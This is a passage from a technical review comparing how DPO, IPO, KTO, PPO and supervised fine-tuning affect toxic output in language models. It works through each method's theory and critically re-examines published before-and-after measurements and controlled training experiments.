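DPO trains on a fixed dataset and controls only the difference between the probabilities of the two responses in each pair, so both probabilities can fall as long as the rejected response's falls faster. Several groups have observed this. The lost probability goes to texts outside the dataset, and Song and colleagues show that this can be desirable. If neither response in the pairs is the best one, and the network has learned which features make a response good, the probability can move to a better response that no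 rater saw. Without such generalisation, it can move to a worse one. A DPO model trained on pairs about swearing might learn to avoid hostility in general, or to be hostile without swearing.

Developers can also generate new pairs from the current model and repeat DPO, which brings the dataset closer to what the model writes. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this raised the share of safe responses from 72% with the original pairs to more than 99%. Song and colleagues kept the original pairs but added a drift penalty computed on fresh samples, which reduced drift by 29% to 40% in two small models.

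### Limited data and imperfect training

Training never reaches the exact optimum. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) analyses the case where the network cannot represent π*. In that case, if the reward model is accurate, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, because RLHF searches for the best model the network can represent, while DPO fits the comparisons. RLHF can also need less data if only a few features of a response influence the raters, since a reward model can learn to ignore the rest. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) shows that when data is scarce, DPO can move far too much probability away from a safe default response, even though its derivation includes a drift penalty.

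PPO can exploit errors in the reward model, and its results depend heavily on settings such as the batch size. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same amount of drift when they trained models to write positive film reviews, while Xu and colleagues found that PPO outperformed DPO in all their tests. If both algorithms had reached their shared optimum, their results would not have differed, so at least one must have fallen short of it in each study.

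### The different targets of IPO and KTO

IPO and KTO do not aim for the same optimum as RLHF and DPO, even in theory. IPO replaces the reward with the probability that a response beats another one drawn from the dataset. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives its optimum:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( E[ p(y beats y′) ] / β )

where the average is over the competing responses y′. Unlike a Bradley-Terry reward, a probability can't exceed 1. The difference matters most when raters always agree. If clean text wins every comparison, no finite reward gap fits the data, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the toxic text becomes ever less likely, whatever the value of β. Datasets built to reduce toxicity often have this property, because the pairs that Li and colleagues used, for example, always favour the non-toxic continuation. In practice,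 training stops long before the probability reaches zero, so the length of the training partly takes over the role of β.

IPO instead has a fixed target for each pair:

L_IPO = E[ ( log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) − 1/(2β) )² ]

In the worked example with β = 0.5, IPO would stop at a toxicity of 8.4% if clean text won every comparison. If clean text won 73% of comparisons and raters split evenly between texts of the same kind, IPO would stop at 13.6%, compared with 3.3% for DPO. Using the same β for both methods therefore does not apply equal pressure. IPO's fixed target can also be too small for hostile prompts. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that if the reference model strongly favours the wrong response, the target has to be large enough to overcome that bias. IPO also does not solve the problem of missing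 responses, because its loss, like DPO's, depends only on the two texts in each pair.

KTO uses single responses labelled good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The loss is

L_KTO = E[ λ − v(x, y) ]

v = λ · σ( β(s − z) ) for a good response, and λ · σ( β(z − s) ) for a bad one

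Here s is log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), z is the model's average drift from the reference model, and λ is a weight that can differ between good and bad responses. A developer who values avoiding toxic text over imitating clean text can give the bad examples a greater weight. Because σ flattens at both ends, a toxic text whose probability has already risen far above the reference level has little influence on training, whereas in DPO a pair in the wrong order has the most influence. Minimising this loss is not the same as maximising the RLHF objective, so the derivation above is no reason to expect KTO to produce π*.

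### Why supervised fine-tuning differs in kind

Unlike all of these, the SFT loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the chosen texts, so after complete training the model would be exactly as toxic as those texts. If the reference model is toxic 20% of the time and 5% of the chosen texts are toxic, toxicity falls to 5%. If 30% are toxic, it rises to 30%, even if each of them was the milder text in its pair. A rater who has to choose between two insults will still mark one as preferred. Training on such a pair with DPO would make the harsher insult less likely relative to the milder one, while SFT would make the milder insult more likely.

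The direction in which each loss pushes the model makes the contrast clearer. For one pair, a step of DPO training changes the model in proportion to

β · w · ( ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) )

where ∇log π(y|x) is the change in the network that most increases the probability of y. The first term in the brackets raises the chosen text, and the second lowers the rejected one. The weight w is one half at the start of training and shrinks as the model learns to separate the two. SFT uses the first term alone, at full weight throughout.

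SFT makes the chosen texts more probable. Since probabilities add up to 1, other texts must become less probable, but the SFT loss does not determine which. The chosen and rejected responses to a hostile forum post may share a topic, slang and even their opening words. In DPO, the contributions of identical opening words cancel exactly, so training concentrates on what distinguishes the clean text from the toxic one. SFT reinforces everything in the chosen text, including the features it shares with toxic replies. If a model previously wrote mostly encyclopedic prose, SFT on clean forum posts could make it more toxic by moving it towards the style of forums.

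The effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) depends on how the texts chosen for training differ from what the model already writes, and on whether those texts resemble the test prompts.

Penalizing toxic texts is not enough by itself. Rafailov and colleagues tried a method that makes chosen texts more likely and rejected ones less likely, but without DPO's weight, which shrinks as the model learns to rank each pair correctly. The model's output could degenerate into nonsense, which a toxicity classifier might well give a low score.

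### Predictions that experiments can test

If the shared optimum predicts practice well, PPO and DPO should produce similar toxicity when they start from the same model, learn from the same comparisons and drift from that model by similar amounts. IPO should come close to them once its β is adjusted to allow the same drift. Changing which responses the raters favor should then affect toxicity more than changing the algorithm.

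Under the coverage argument, DPO should do worse relative to PPO when its preference pairs come from another model or leave out a kind of toxicity that PPO's reward model can detect. Sampling new pairs from the model being trained should narrow the difference.

SFT on the preferred texts alone should reduce toxicity if those texts are less toxic than the model's usual output, and could increase it if they are not. DPO on the full pairs should reduce toxicity in both cases, as long as the rejected texts are more toxic than the preferred ones. An experiment that measured the toxicity of the preferred texts before training could test this.

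The formula for π* also predicts that preference tuning will preserve differences between prompts. The prompts that led the reference model to produce the most toxic text should still produce the most after tuning, but at a lower rate. If one reference model is half as toxic as another, it should still be roughly half as toxic after both are tuned.

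## Released models before and after tuning

When a developer releases both a base model and its tuned version, anyone can give the two the same prompts and compare the results. Such comparisons show how the developer's tuning as a whole affects toxic output, but it is much harder to tell from them which part of the tuning made the difference.

### InstructGPT and Llama 2-Chat

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 on prompts from Gehman and colleagues' dataset. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without the instruction. When they explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

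This pattern suggests that tuning mainly made the model better at following the prompt, including in tone. That fits how OpenAI collected its preference data. The contractors put helpfulness first when they ranked responses for training, so their rankings did little to train the reward model to give low scores to abuse that a user had requested.

Human raters broadly agreed with the classifier. They rated a version that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning the least toxic, but they also liked it least, and its text followed least well from the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues therefore suspected that it often wrote very short or broken responses.

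A year later, Meta reported a far larger reduction. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) tested the *Llama 2* models on ToxiGen prompts, using the classifier built for that dataset. The largest base model wrote toxic text in 24.6% of cases and its chat version in 0.01%. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, so its chat models lost reward for unsafe text even when a user asked for it. This may explain part of the difference from InstructGPT, although the two companies also used different prompts and classifiers.

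### Sixty-two models in three groups

Jain and colleagues made the broadest comparison, sampling ten completions for each of 5,000 prompts per language. The base models had an average toxicity of 0.281, and both groups of tuned models scored clearly lower. Compared with the base models, the effect size was 0.40 for instruction-tuned models and 0.43 for preference-tuned ones. The effect size between the two tuned groups was only 0.02, in favour of preference tuning.

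The effect size here is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a value of 0.40 means that a randomly chosen score from the base group is higher than one from the instruction-tuned group about 61% of the time. A value of 0.02 lowers this to 50.6%, barely above chance. The tiny difference between the tuned groups is statistically significant only because the sample is so large.

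The three groups contain different model families of different sizes, and Jain and colleagues tested them in different languages, so the results do not show that preference tuning adds nothing to instruction tuning. Size alone affects toxicity among base models. In the Pythia family, which keeps the training data constant, average toxicity rises from 0.210 for the smallest model to 0.328 for one with 6.9 billion parameters. The preference-tuned group also includes about a dozen models from Archangel, a research suite for comparing algorithms. These models average between 0.27 and 0.29, which is no better than a typical base model, and they raise the group's average toxicity.

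Another problem is that instruction data may come from preference-tuned models. For example, the instruction data for Tulu 2, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 2, includes many responses written by ChatGPT and GPT-4. Llama-2-7B has an average toxicity of 0.271 in German, English, Spanish and French, and the Tulu version has 0.087 after instruction tuning alone. Training on these responses could give the model the effects of OpenAI's preference tuning without any preference tuning of its own.

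In the Tulu 2 family, adding preference tuning with DPO to the instruction-tuned 7B and 13B models lowered toxicity probability, the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion. It fell from 12.0% to 9.5% in the 7B model and from 24.4% to 14.3% in the 13B model. Average toxicity rose slightly in the 7B model, to 0.096, but fell from 0.135 to 0.108 in the 13B model.

### How closely the output follows the prompt

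Jain and colleagues also measured how strongly the toxicity of a completion correlates with that of its prompt. The correlation was 0.65 for base models, 0.49 for preference-tuned models and 0.44 for instruction-tuned models. Tuning therefore weakens the tendency to match the prompt's toxicity but does not remove it.

Splitting the prompts by toxicity explains why the preference-tuned models came out above the instruction-tuned ones:

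| Group | All prompts | Mild prompts | Highly toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Preference-tuned | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

Most of the difference comes from mild prompts, to which preference-tuned models respond in a similarly mild tone. Jain and colleagues infer that preference-tuned models are better protected against highly toxic prompts. But the figures of 0.16 and 0.18 are too close to support much of a difference, and a correlation doesn't show how toxic the completions are. A model that answered every hateful prompt with text at the same high level of toxicity would show no correlation.

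The correlations also vary widely within the tuned groups. The correlation is 0.68 for the Archangel models, about the same as for untuned Pythia models, but 0.32 for Tulu 2. Knowing that a developer used preference tuning is evidently not enough to predict how a model will respond to a toxic prompt.

### Pairs from the same family

Comparing each tuned model with its own base model removes the differences between families. The detailed results of Jain and colleagues contain several such pairs:

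| Base model and tuned version | Average toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B → chat | 0.298 → 0.076 | 50.7% → 0.5% |
| Llama-2-7B → chat | 0.271 → 0.093 | 48.1% → 0.7% |
| StableLM-2-1.6B → Zephyr | 0.303 → 0.173 | 47.6% → 29.3% |
| Mistral-7B → Instruct | 0.273 → 0.184 | 46.0% → 34.4% |
| Swallow-7B → Instruct | 0.311 → 0.159 | 52.0% → 45.4% |
| MPT-7B → Instruct | 0.285 → 0.287 | 44.3% → 45.2% |

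The Swallow figures are for Japanese and the MPT figures for English, while the others cover the same four European languages as above. The results range from near-elimination of toxic output in Llama 2 to no improvement in MPT. Swallow's result again depends heavily on the measure. Tuning halved its average toxicity, but nearly as many prompts as before led to at least one toxic completion in ten.

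Hawkins and colleagues gave four base models and their tuned versions 2,400 English prompts: 1,000 drawn at random from Gehman and colleagues' dataset, 1,000 from its most severely toxic part, and 100 each about race, gender, age and religion. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each produced a single completion per prompt. Completions stopped after 50 tokens. The table gives the share of completions that a hate-speech classifier marked as toxic.

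| Model | All prompts | Severely toxic prompts | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% → 6.3% | 15.2% → 7.8% | 2.2% → 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% → 4.1% | 14.0% → 7.2% | 2.1% → 1.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% → 1.1% | 8.7% → 1.5% | 1.3% → 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% → 0.6% | 10.4% → 1.1% | 1.5% → 0.2% |

All four models were less toxic overall after tuning, and a Bayesian analysis of the underlying scores found a credible difference in each case. The reduction ranged from about a third in Llama-2-7B to more than 90% in Gemma-2-2B.

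Llama-2-7B's overall improvement came from the severely toxic prompts, where tuning cut the number of toxic completions from 152 to 78. On the other 1,400 prompts together, the number rose from 68 to 72. The rate fell from 16% to 8% on prompts about religion and from 12% to 9% on those about age, but rose from 7% to 15% on prompts about gender, from 11% to 12% on those about race, and slightly on the random prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate on prompts about religion rose from 4% to 9%.

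These increases are weak evidence of harm. With 100 prompts on each topic, one completion changes the rate by a percentage point. If the two sets of completions were independent samples, a difference as large as the one for gender would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and Hawkins and colleagues made 16 comparisons of this size. The random set is ten times as large, but the increase there was only six completions in a thousand. A safer reading is that tuning had little effect on Llama-2-7B's responses to ordinary prompts, which rarely led to hate speech even before tuning.

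Three tests of the chat version of Llama-2-7B gave very different results. On ToxiGen, Meta found practically no toxic output. Jain and colleagues found a drop of two thirds in average toxicity and of nearly 99% in toxicity probability, while Hawkins and colleagues measured a drop of about a third. The tests used different classifiers and may also have formatted their prompts differently. Developers train chat models on conversations with special markers around each turn. Jain and colleagues added these markers where a model's documentation called for them, but Hawkins and colleagues don't mention any in describing their method. Without the markers, a chat model may simply continue the text it receives, much as a base model would.

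### What else changes between the two versions

Comparing a base model with its tuned version rules out differences in pretraining but leaves most other explanations open. Between the base model and the release, a developer typically adds instruction data and preference data, chooses an algorithm to learn from them, and may revise each several times. The results of Hawkins and colleagues therefore can't show whether Gemma improved because of the demonstrations Google chose, the preferences it collected or the way it trained on them.

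Tuning also changes how a model responds to an unfinished sentence. A base model continues it, while a chat model may comment on it, ask what the user wants or decline to continue. When it does, its toxicity score falls because it is doing a different task, and it may still write toxic text if something causes it to continue text as a base model would.

Developers also choose which version to release. If they test several candidates on public prompt sets and publish the one with the best scores, the published model will do better on those sets than on new prompts. Even a large drop in toxicity on a well-known benchmark may therefore be partly due to this selection, not only to training.

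### Tests of tuned models in 2026

Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, tested two pairs of models, before and after tuning, on toxic and non-toxic prompts from the DecodingTrust benchmark. They scored the output with Perspective API, and the table shows the toxicity probability.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
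| Llama 3.1 8B → Instruct | 98.75% → 62.79% | 20.33% → 2.58% |
| Mistral 7B → Instruct | 99.50% → 79.26% | 21.67% → 4.67% |

The figures make sense as the usual share of prompts with at least one toxic completion. The paper describes them as average toxicity scores, but that can't be right, because the Llama base model's average would then be 0.99, higher than the 0.84 the paper gives for that model's worst completions.

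Tuning reduced toxicity probability by a larger proportion on harmless prompts than on toxic ones, partly because this measure hardly changes near its upper limit. The worst completions on toxic prompts still became noticeably less toxic, with expected maximum toxicity falling from 0.84 to 0.56 in Llama and from 0.86 to 0.66 in Mistral. Some responses fell between compliance and refusal. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model finishes an insult and then adds that it can't engage with that kind of language.

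*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* reports toxicity rates of 33.7% to 39.5% for four tuned models on ToxiGen, as measured by Perspective API. The study has no corresponding figures for base models, so it can't show what effect tuning had. The rates may also be too high, because ToxiGen prompts are about minorities and Perspective tends to overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions them.

The same study found that tuning can greatly improve a model's ability to recognise toxic text. When classifying ToxiGen sentences, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless ones, and the tuned version only 1%. Both caught all the toxic sentences. Yet the tuned version wrote toxic text in response to 39.5% of prompts, more than any of the other three, so being able to recognise toxic text evidently does not stop a model from producing it.

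*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) examined how tuned models respond to different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. The study used about 1,200 toxic prompts with three kinds of system prompt. Benign ones simply ask for helpful responses, non-toxic ones forbid offensive content, and adversarial ones encourage it. Five instruction-tuned models had an average toxicity of 17.7 on a scale from 0 to 100 with benign system prompts, and 13.5 with non-toxic ones.

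Some models, like InstructGPT in 2022, also produced more toxic text when instructed to. The average toxicity of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rose from 27.4 with benign system prompts to 57.7 with adversarial ones. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct stayed at 8.1, so training a model to follow instructions doesn't have to make it more toxic on request.

Four studies have now measured the toxicity of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with results between 3% and 63%:

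| Study | Prompts | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|
| Kini and colleagues | Toxic, with benign system prompts | 3.2% of responses |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Mixed, with many severely toxic ones | 4.1% of responses |
| *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* | ToxiGen | 39.5% of responses |
| Zhang and colleagues | Toxic | 62.8%, toxicity probability |

The gap between the first and last rows is the most surprising, since both studies used toxic prompts from DecodingTrust and scored the output with Perspective. Much of it may come from how toxic responses were counted. If each response has a 3.2% chance of being toxic, independently of the others, the chance of at least one toxic response in 25 is about 56%.

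### Reasoning models

Developers increasingly train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps with mathematics and programming. Kini and colleagues tested whether these reasoning models still produce as little toxic text as ordinary instruction-tuned ones. They scored only the final answers.

Kini and colleagues grouped the reasoning models by training method. With benign system prompts, average toxicity was 41.9 for models trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, 31.4 for those trained by reinforcement learning, and 20.3 for those trained by distillation, in which a smaller model imitates the output of a larger one. The instruction-tuned models averaged 17.7. The researchers conclude that supervised fine-tuning is the most harmful of the three methods.

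That ranking depends on comparing every group with the same five instruction-tuned models, although each group has counterparts for only some of them. Comparing each reasoning model with its own baseline gives a different picture:

| Training method | Benign system prompts | Non-toxic system prompts | Adversarial system prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (3 models) | 24.0 → 41.9 | 18.7 → 40.9 | 47.5 → 49.2 |
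| Reinforcement learning (3 models) | 9.7 → 31.4 | 6.8 → 20.9 | 22.7 → 44.9 |
| Distillation (4 models) | 20.0 → 20.3 | 15.6 → 13.8 | 37.7 → 45.1 |

With benign system prompts, the increase is now larger for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning still has the largest increase when the system prompt forbids toxic content. The prohibition lowered the average for the supervised fine-tuned models only from 41.9 to 40.9.

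The average change after distillation combines increases in some models with decreases in others, so training a model to reason doesn't always make it more toxic. With benign system prompts, toxicity fell from 32.6 to 15.7 in the 7B Qwen model and from 27.4 to 22.4 in the 14B version, but rose from 11.9 to 23.3 in the 1.5B version and from 8.1 to 19.7 in the Llama model.

Some of these pairs are also not true before-and-after comparisons. DeepSeek made the distilled models from base models, not from the instruction-tuned versions used as baselines. Qwen3-4B, one of the reinforcement-learning models, came out before its baseline. Another, DeepScaleR, started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model. Its average toxicity is 23.6, compared with 23.3 for that model, so the reinforcement learning itself seems to have added almost no toxicity.

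The labels also don't separate the methods cleanly. The s1.1 models, which make up the supervised fine-tuning group, learned from about 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek's R1 model. The distilled models also learned by supervised fine-tuning, on about 800,000 examples curated with R1, so the loss function can't explain the difference between the two groups. The amount and content of the data, or the starting model, are more likely causes.

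Kini and colleagues suggest that toxicity rises because the models drift from their instruction-tuned versions. Among the 1.5B models, the one that drifted most on benign toxicity prompts, by 474, was also the most toxic. The other two drifted by 346 and 357 and were nearly equal in toxicity. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and drift also grows with text length, so it tends to be higher for models that write out their reasoning. The researchers treat drift as a warning sign and don't claim it is the cause.

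### What developers publish now

Developers of leading models used to report toxicity scores. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 produced toxic text for 0.73% of prompts from Gehman and colleagues' dataset, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Both models had already been tuned, so the figures compare two products rather than one model before and after tuning.

Such figures have become rare. In a survey of technical reports, Kini and colleagues found safety and bias tests but no toxicity results for OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 or for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in 2026. They found no safety, bias or toxicity tests for Qwen3. The survey has at least one error, since it lists GPT-4 as lacking a toxicity test when GPT-4 had one.

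System cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, now focus on how models respond to requests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives the share of responses that comply with the company's content policy when users ask for forbidden material, including hateful content. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports how often the model responds safely to harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. These tests are closer to how people use an assistant, but they don't show how a model would continue a hateful forum post if it were given only the post.

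Outsiders can't test these models before and after tuning, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions. The before-and-after comparisons come from open models instead, most with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

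## Experiments that change only the training method

Researchers can isolate the effect of a training method by training copies of one model on the same data with different methods, then giving every copy the same prompts. Few such experiments measure toxicity, and most of those that do also change something besides the method, such as the size of the training steps.

### DPO, IPO, KTO and PPO on the same data

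Jain and colleagues found no considerable difference between preference-tuning algorithms in two sets of models that others had trained. One set started from TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The other, the Archangel suite, started from Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Neither set includes all four algorithms, so the study does not directly compare PPO with IPO. The figures are for English prompts.

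| | TinyLlama | Archangel |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | DPO, IPO, KTO | DPO, KTO, PPO |
| Average toxicity | 0.299 to 0.301 | 0.266 to 0.292 |
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.481 to 0.486 | 0.476 to 0.502 |
| Toxicity probability | 48.3% to 48.9% | 48.5% to 52.0% |

The effect size between algorithms was below 0.1, which is very small. The Archangel models also differ in size, and only some went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first, yet their average toxicity differs by at most 0.026. In the same study, the average toxicity of Llama 2 and its chat versions differs by about 0.2.

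These results are good evidence that the algorithms had similar effects on this data, but much weaker evidence that they are equally good at reducing toxicity, because there is little sign that any of them reduced it. The Archangel models were about as toxic as a typical base model, and all three TinyLlama models scored above the base-model average of 0.281. The toxicity of the TinyLlama completions also correlated more strongly with that of the prompts (0.74) than in any other model family. Jain and colleagues don't report scores for TinyLlama or the original Llama before tuning, so the exact effect of the tuning is unknown. But if no algorithm reduced toxicity much, comparing them can't show which one would reduce it most on better data.

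Jain and colleagues suggest that the choice of algorithm may matter less than the preference data. Their result is compatible with this, but an experiment that holds the data constant can't test it. They don't describe the data, though the scores suggest that the models learned little about toxicity from it. They also don't say whether the Archangel models tuned with PPO learned from newly generated responses, as PPO normally requires. If those models learned from a fixed dataset instead, the comparison leaves out PPO's main theoretical advantage over DPO.

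### Toxicity after each stage of RLHF

*More RLHF, More Trust?* includes the untuned models that this comparison lacks. Three Harvard researchers trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 7 billion, on about 100,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. The dataset is a general-purpose collection of conversations between people and AI assistants. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred response in each pair, then trained one copy of the fine-tuned model with PPO and another with DPO.

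The researchers tested every version on about 1,200 prompts from Gehman and colleagues' dataset that easily draw toxic continuations, and on about 1,200 harmless ones. They used a system prompt to tell the model either that it should align with human morals or that toxic, rude language was preferred. For each prompt, the models wrote five continuations of up to 50 tokens, and the researchers measured expected maximum toxicity (EMT) with Perspective API.

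Toxicity rose slightly after SFT, then fell after PPO or DPO to about its original level. The pattern was the same for all four combinations of prompts and system prompts. The net change was an increase for some models and a decrease for others, and was often within the margin of error.

Weak training can't explain why toxicity hardly changed, because the same training changed other behaviour considerably. The models' rate of agreement with stereotyped statements about demographic groups rose from below 40% to above 80%, mostly during SFT. The share of immoral actions that the models failed to recognise as wrong fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and to 40.3% after DPO. Accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by a quarter on average.

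The researchers attribute these results to the training data. They scored the training responses with Perspective and found that 5.7% of the chosen responses were toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Average toxicity scores were 0.13 and 0.18, respectively. They argue that SFT makes the model imitate the toxic responses among the chosen ones, and that PPO or DPO then reduces toxicity because the rejected responses are usually more toxic.

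The explanation for the fall is more convincing than the one for the rise. A toxicity rate of 5.7% is low for a model given prompts that easily provoke toxic text, so imitating the chosen responses perfectly might well have made the model less toxic. But conversations are very different from half-finished sentences, and what SFT teaches a model about one may not carry over to the other. The rise was also small enough that it may be due to chance.

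The figures do show that these pairs provide little information about toxicity. If the toxicity of one response in a pair is independent of the other's, exactly one response is toxic in about 13% of pairs, and the clean response wins 61% of those. In practice, a provocative conversation probably makes both responses more likely to be toxic. Fewer pairs would then be informative, but the clean response would win a larger share of them.

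In theory, a 61% preference should still have a large effect. With the β of 0.1 that the researchers used for DPO, the optimal model, π*, would have its odds of producing toxic text divided by about 80. The real models did not come close to that reduction. Training stopped well short of the optimum, and a model trained on whole conversations can also learn many other differences between chosen and rejected responses.

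PPO and DPO both made the output less varied. The researchers measured the perplexity of each model's own text, which is lower when the model's choices are more predictable. In the Llama model, it fell from 6.38 to 6.10 after SFT, then to 5.72 after PPO or 5.94 after DPO. It also fell in the other three models. This makes the toxicity result harder to interpret, because the worst of five similar continuations tends to be less extreme than the worst of five varied ones. A model's EMT could therefore stay the same even if its average toxicity rose a little.

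The comparison of PPO with DPO isn't perfectly matched either. PPO used a β of 0.05, half the value for DPO, and its objective included an extra term that rewarded the model for continuing to predict ordinary text. PPO's reward model also agreed with the human choice in only 69% of unseen pairs. The similar results show that neither setup reduced toxicity much on this data, but not that the two algorithms would perform equally under matched conditions.

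### Good examples with and without bad ones

*Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024) uses pairs of continuations that differ mainly in toxicity. The dataset, which Lee and colleagues published in 2024, has about 25,000 prompts taken from Wikipedia articles, each with one toxic and one non-toxic machine-written continuation. One prompt describes how a pop song performed in the charts. The preferred continuation discusses the song's reception in clean but rather confused prose, and the rejected one soon includes an expletive.

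The researchers began with seven instruction-tuned models and dropped three that often responded in the wrong language. They trained the other four with DPO on the full pairs and, separately, with SFT on the prompts and preferred continuations alone. They also tried SFT on more than 90,000 news-site comments that at most a tenth of human raters had called toxic. In all cases, they trained only a small set of weights added to the original network.

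For the test, each model wrote 25 completions of up to 20 tokens for each prompt from RTP-LX, the multilingual version of Gehman and colleagues' dataset. All training was in English. The table gives EMT averaged over 16 other languages, and the results in English followed the same pattern.

| Model | Before | SFT on comments | SFT on preferred texts | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 0.541 | 0.570 | 0.576 | 0.318 |
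| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.472 | 0.535 | 0.534 | 0.284 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.495 | 0.559 | 0.571 | 0.442 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.539 | 0.571 | 0.566 | 0.341 |

DPO lowered toxicity in all four models, by about 40% in three of them but only 11% in Gemma. SFT raised it in all four, whether the model learned from the preferred texts or from the comments. (Elsewhere, the paper gives Gemma's starting value as 0.481, which makes the improvement from DPO slightly smaller and the increase from SFT slightly larger.)

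The scores include only completions in the language of the prompt, so a model could not lower its score by answering in harmless English. When Neplenbroek and colleagues included all completions, the results were almost the same.

DPO also had drawbacks. The researchers tested the models on neutral sentences and measured fluency by how predictable the text was to another language model. They measured diversity as the share of distinct words that had not already appeared in the prompt. In the languages other than English, DPO increased diversity, but it made both Aya models less fluent and made Llama 3.1 switch to another language more often. Toxicity fell most in these three models, so poorer text may account for part of the improvement. In English, the main drawback was also lower fluency.

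SFT had different drawbacks. Outside English, the models answered fewer knowledge questions correctly, stayed in the right language less often and used less varied wording, but their text became more fluent. In English, their output became less diverse and their answers to questions got worse. In this experiment, SFT had several of the usual drawbacks of detoxification without making the models less toxic.

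Two people also read completions of the prompts that had originally led to the most and least toxic text. Before the extra training, the least toxic completions typically treated the abusive prompt as a quotation or a headline, and DPO strengthened this tendency. Given a stream of insults, the DPO version of Aya Expanse ended the sentence and attributed it to a family in a news story, while the version trained on preferred texts repeated the abuse. Models trained on preferred texts wrote the most slurs. Those trained on comments tended to repeat toxic parts of the prompt or finish the sentence in milder but still hostile words.

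The examples suggest that lower scores after DPO reflect a real change in behaviour, not just broken text. But they also show that a completion can present hatred as a quotation and still leave the hateful prompt unchallenged. Perspective may rate such a completion as harmless because it scores the completion alone.

### Why clean examples may have raised toxicity

The lack of bad examples is a better explanation for SFT's failure to lower toxicity than for the rise in toxicity. The preferred texts taught the models to continue Wikipedia articles politely, but SFT showed them no abusive prompts and no slurs to avoid, so it gave little guidance for the test prompts. DPO used the same harmless prompts, but it paired each preferred continuation with a toxic one and made the toxic one less likely. If a model learns from these pairs to avoid slurs in general, it can also avoid them after an abusive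 prompt.

A rise in toxicity must have some further cause. Abusive language hidden in the training texts is unlikely to be the cause, because two very different collections of clean text had nearly the same effect.

Another possibility is that SFT partly undid the earlier tuning. All four models had been trained to behave as assistants, but the preferred texts continue documents as a base model would. Training on these texts could weaken the models' tendency to turn an abusive prompt into a quotation. The worse answers to knowledge questions also fit this explanation, since they suggest that the models lost earlier skills.

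The base models' scores allow a partial check of whether SFT reverses earlier tuning. If it does, it should move each model towards the toxicity of its base version. In languages other than English, base Gemma had an EMT of 0.597, and the instruction-tuned version had 0.495. SFT on the preferred texts raised the latter to 0.571, most of the way back to the base score. Base Llama 3.1 scored 0.517, slightly less than the instruction-tuned version's 0.539, but SFT raised the score to 0.566. A return to base-model behaviour can't explain the Llama result by itself.

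In English, both base models were more toxic than their tuned versions (0.737 against 0.586 for Gemma and 0.693 against 0.624 for Llama). It is therefore still possible for Llama in English that SFT weakened the assistant behaviour learned in earlier tuning. Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained the two base models directly. SFT on the preferred texts did not effectively reduce their toxicity either, even though they had no assistant behaviour to lose, while DPO did better. The lack of bad examples in SFT therefore seems to matter whether or not a model has already been tuned.

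A third possible explanation is the training settings. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was 30 times as high for SFT as for DPO. The SFT loss also has no reference model to keep the network near its starting point. Larger steps without that constraint could erase earlier tuning regardless of what the training texts contain. Checkpoints of Llama 3.1 are consistent with this, because SFT made its large changes in the first 20% to 30% of training, while DPO changed the model gradually throughout.

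An SFT run at DPO's learning rate would help separate these explanations, but Neplenbroek and colleagues don't report one. The closest substitute is *More RLHF, More Trust?*, which started from base models and used the same or nearly the same learning rate for SFT and DPO. Toxicity still rose slightly after SFT, although not reliably. This is weak evidence that large steps and lost assistant behaviour aren't the only causes.

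SFT can remove unwanted behaviour when its examples directly oppose that behaviour. Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to reduce stereotyping, using a dataset of sentences that people had rewritten to change the gender, ethnicity or age of those described. SFT on these sentences reduced bias more than DPO on a much smaller set of about 1,100 pairs. A comparable dataset for toxicity might contain abusive prompts followed by calm continuations, but Wikipedia-style prose and polite comments don't provide such examples.

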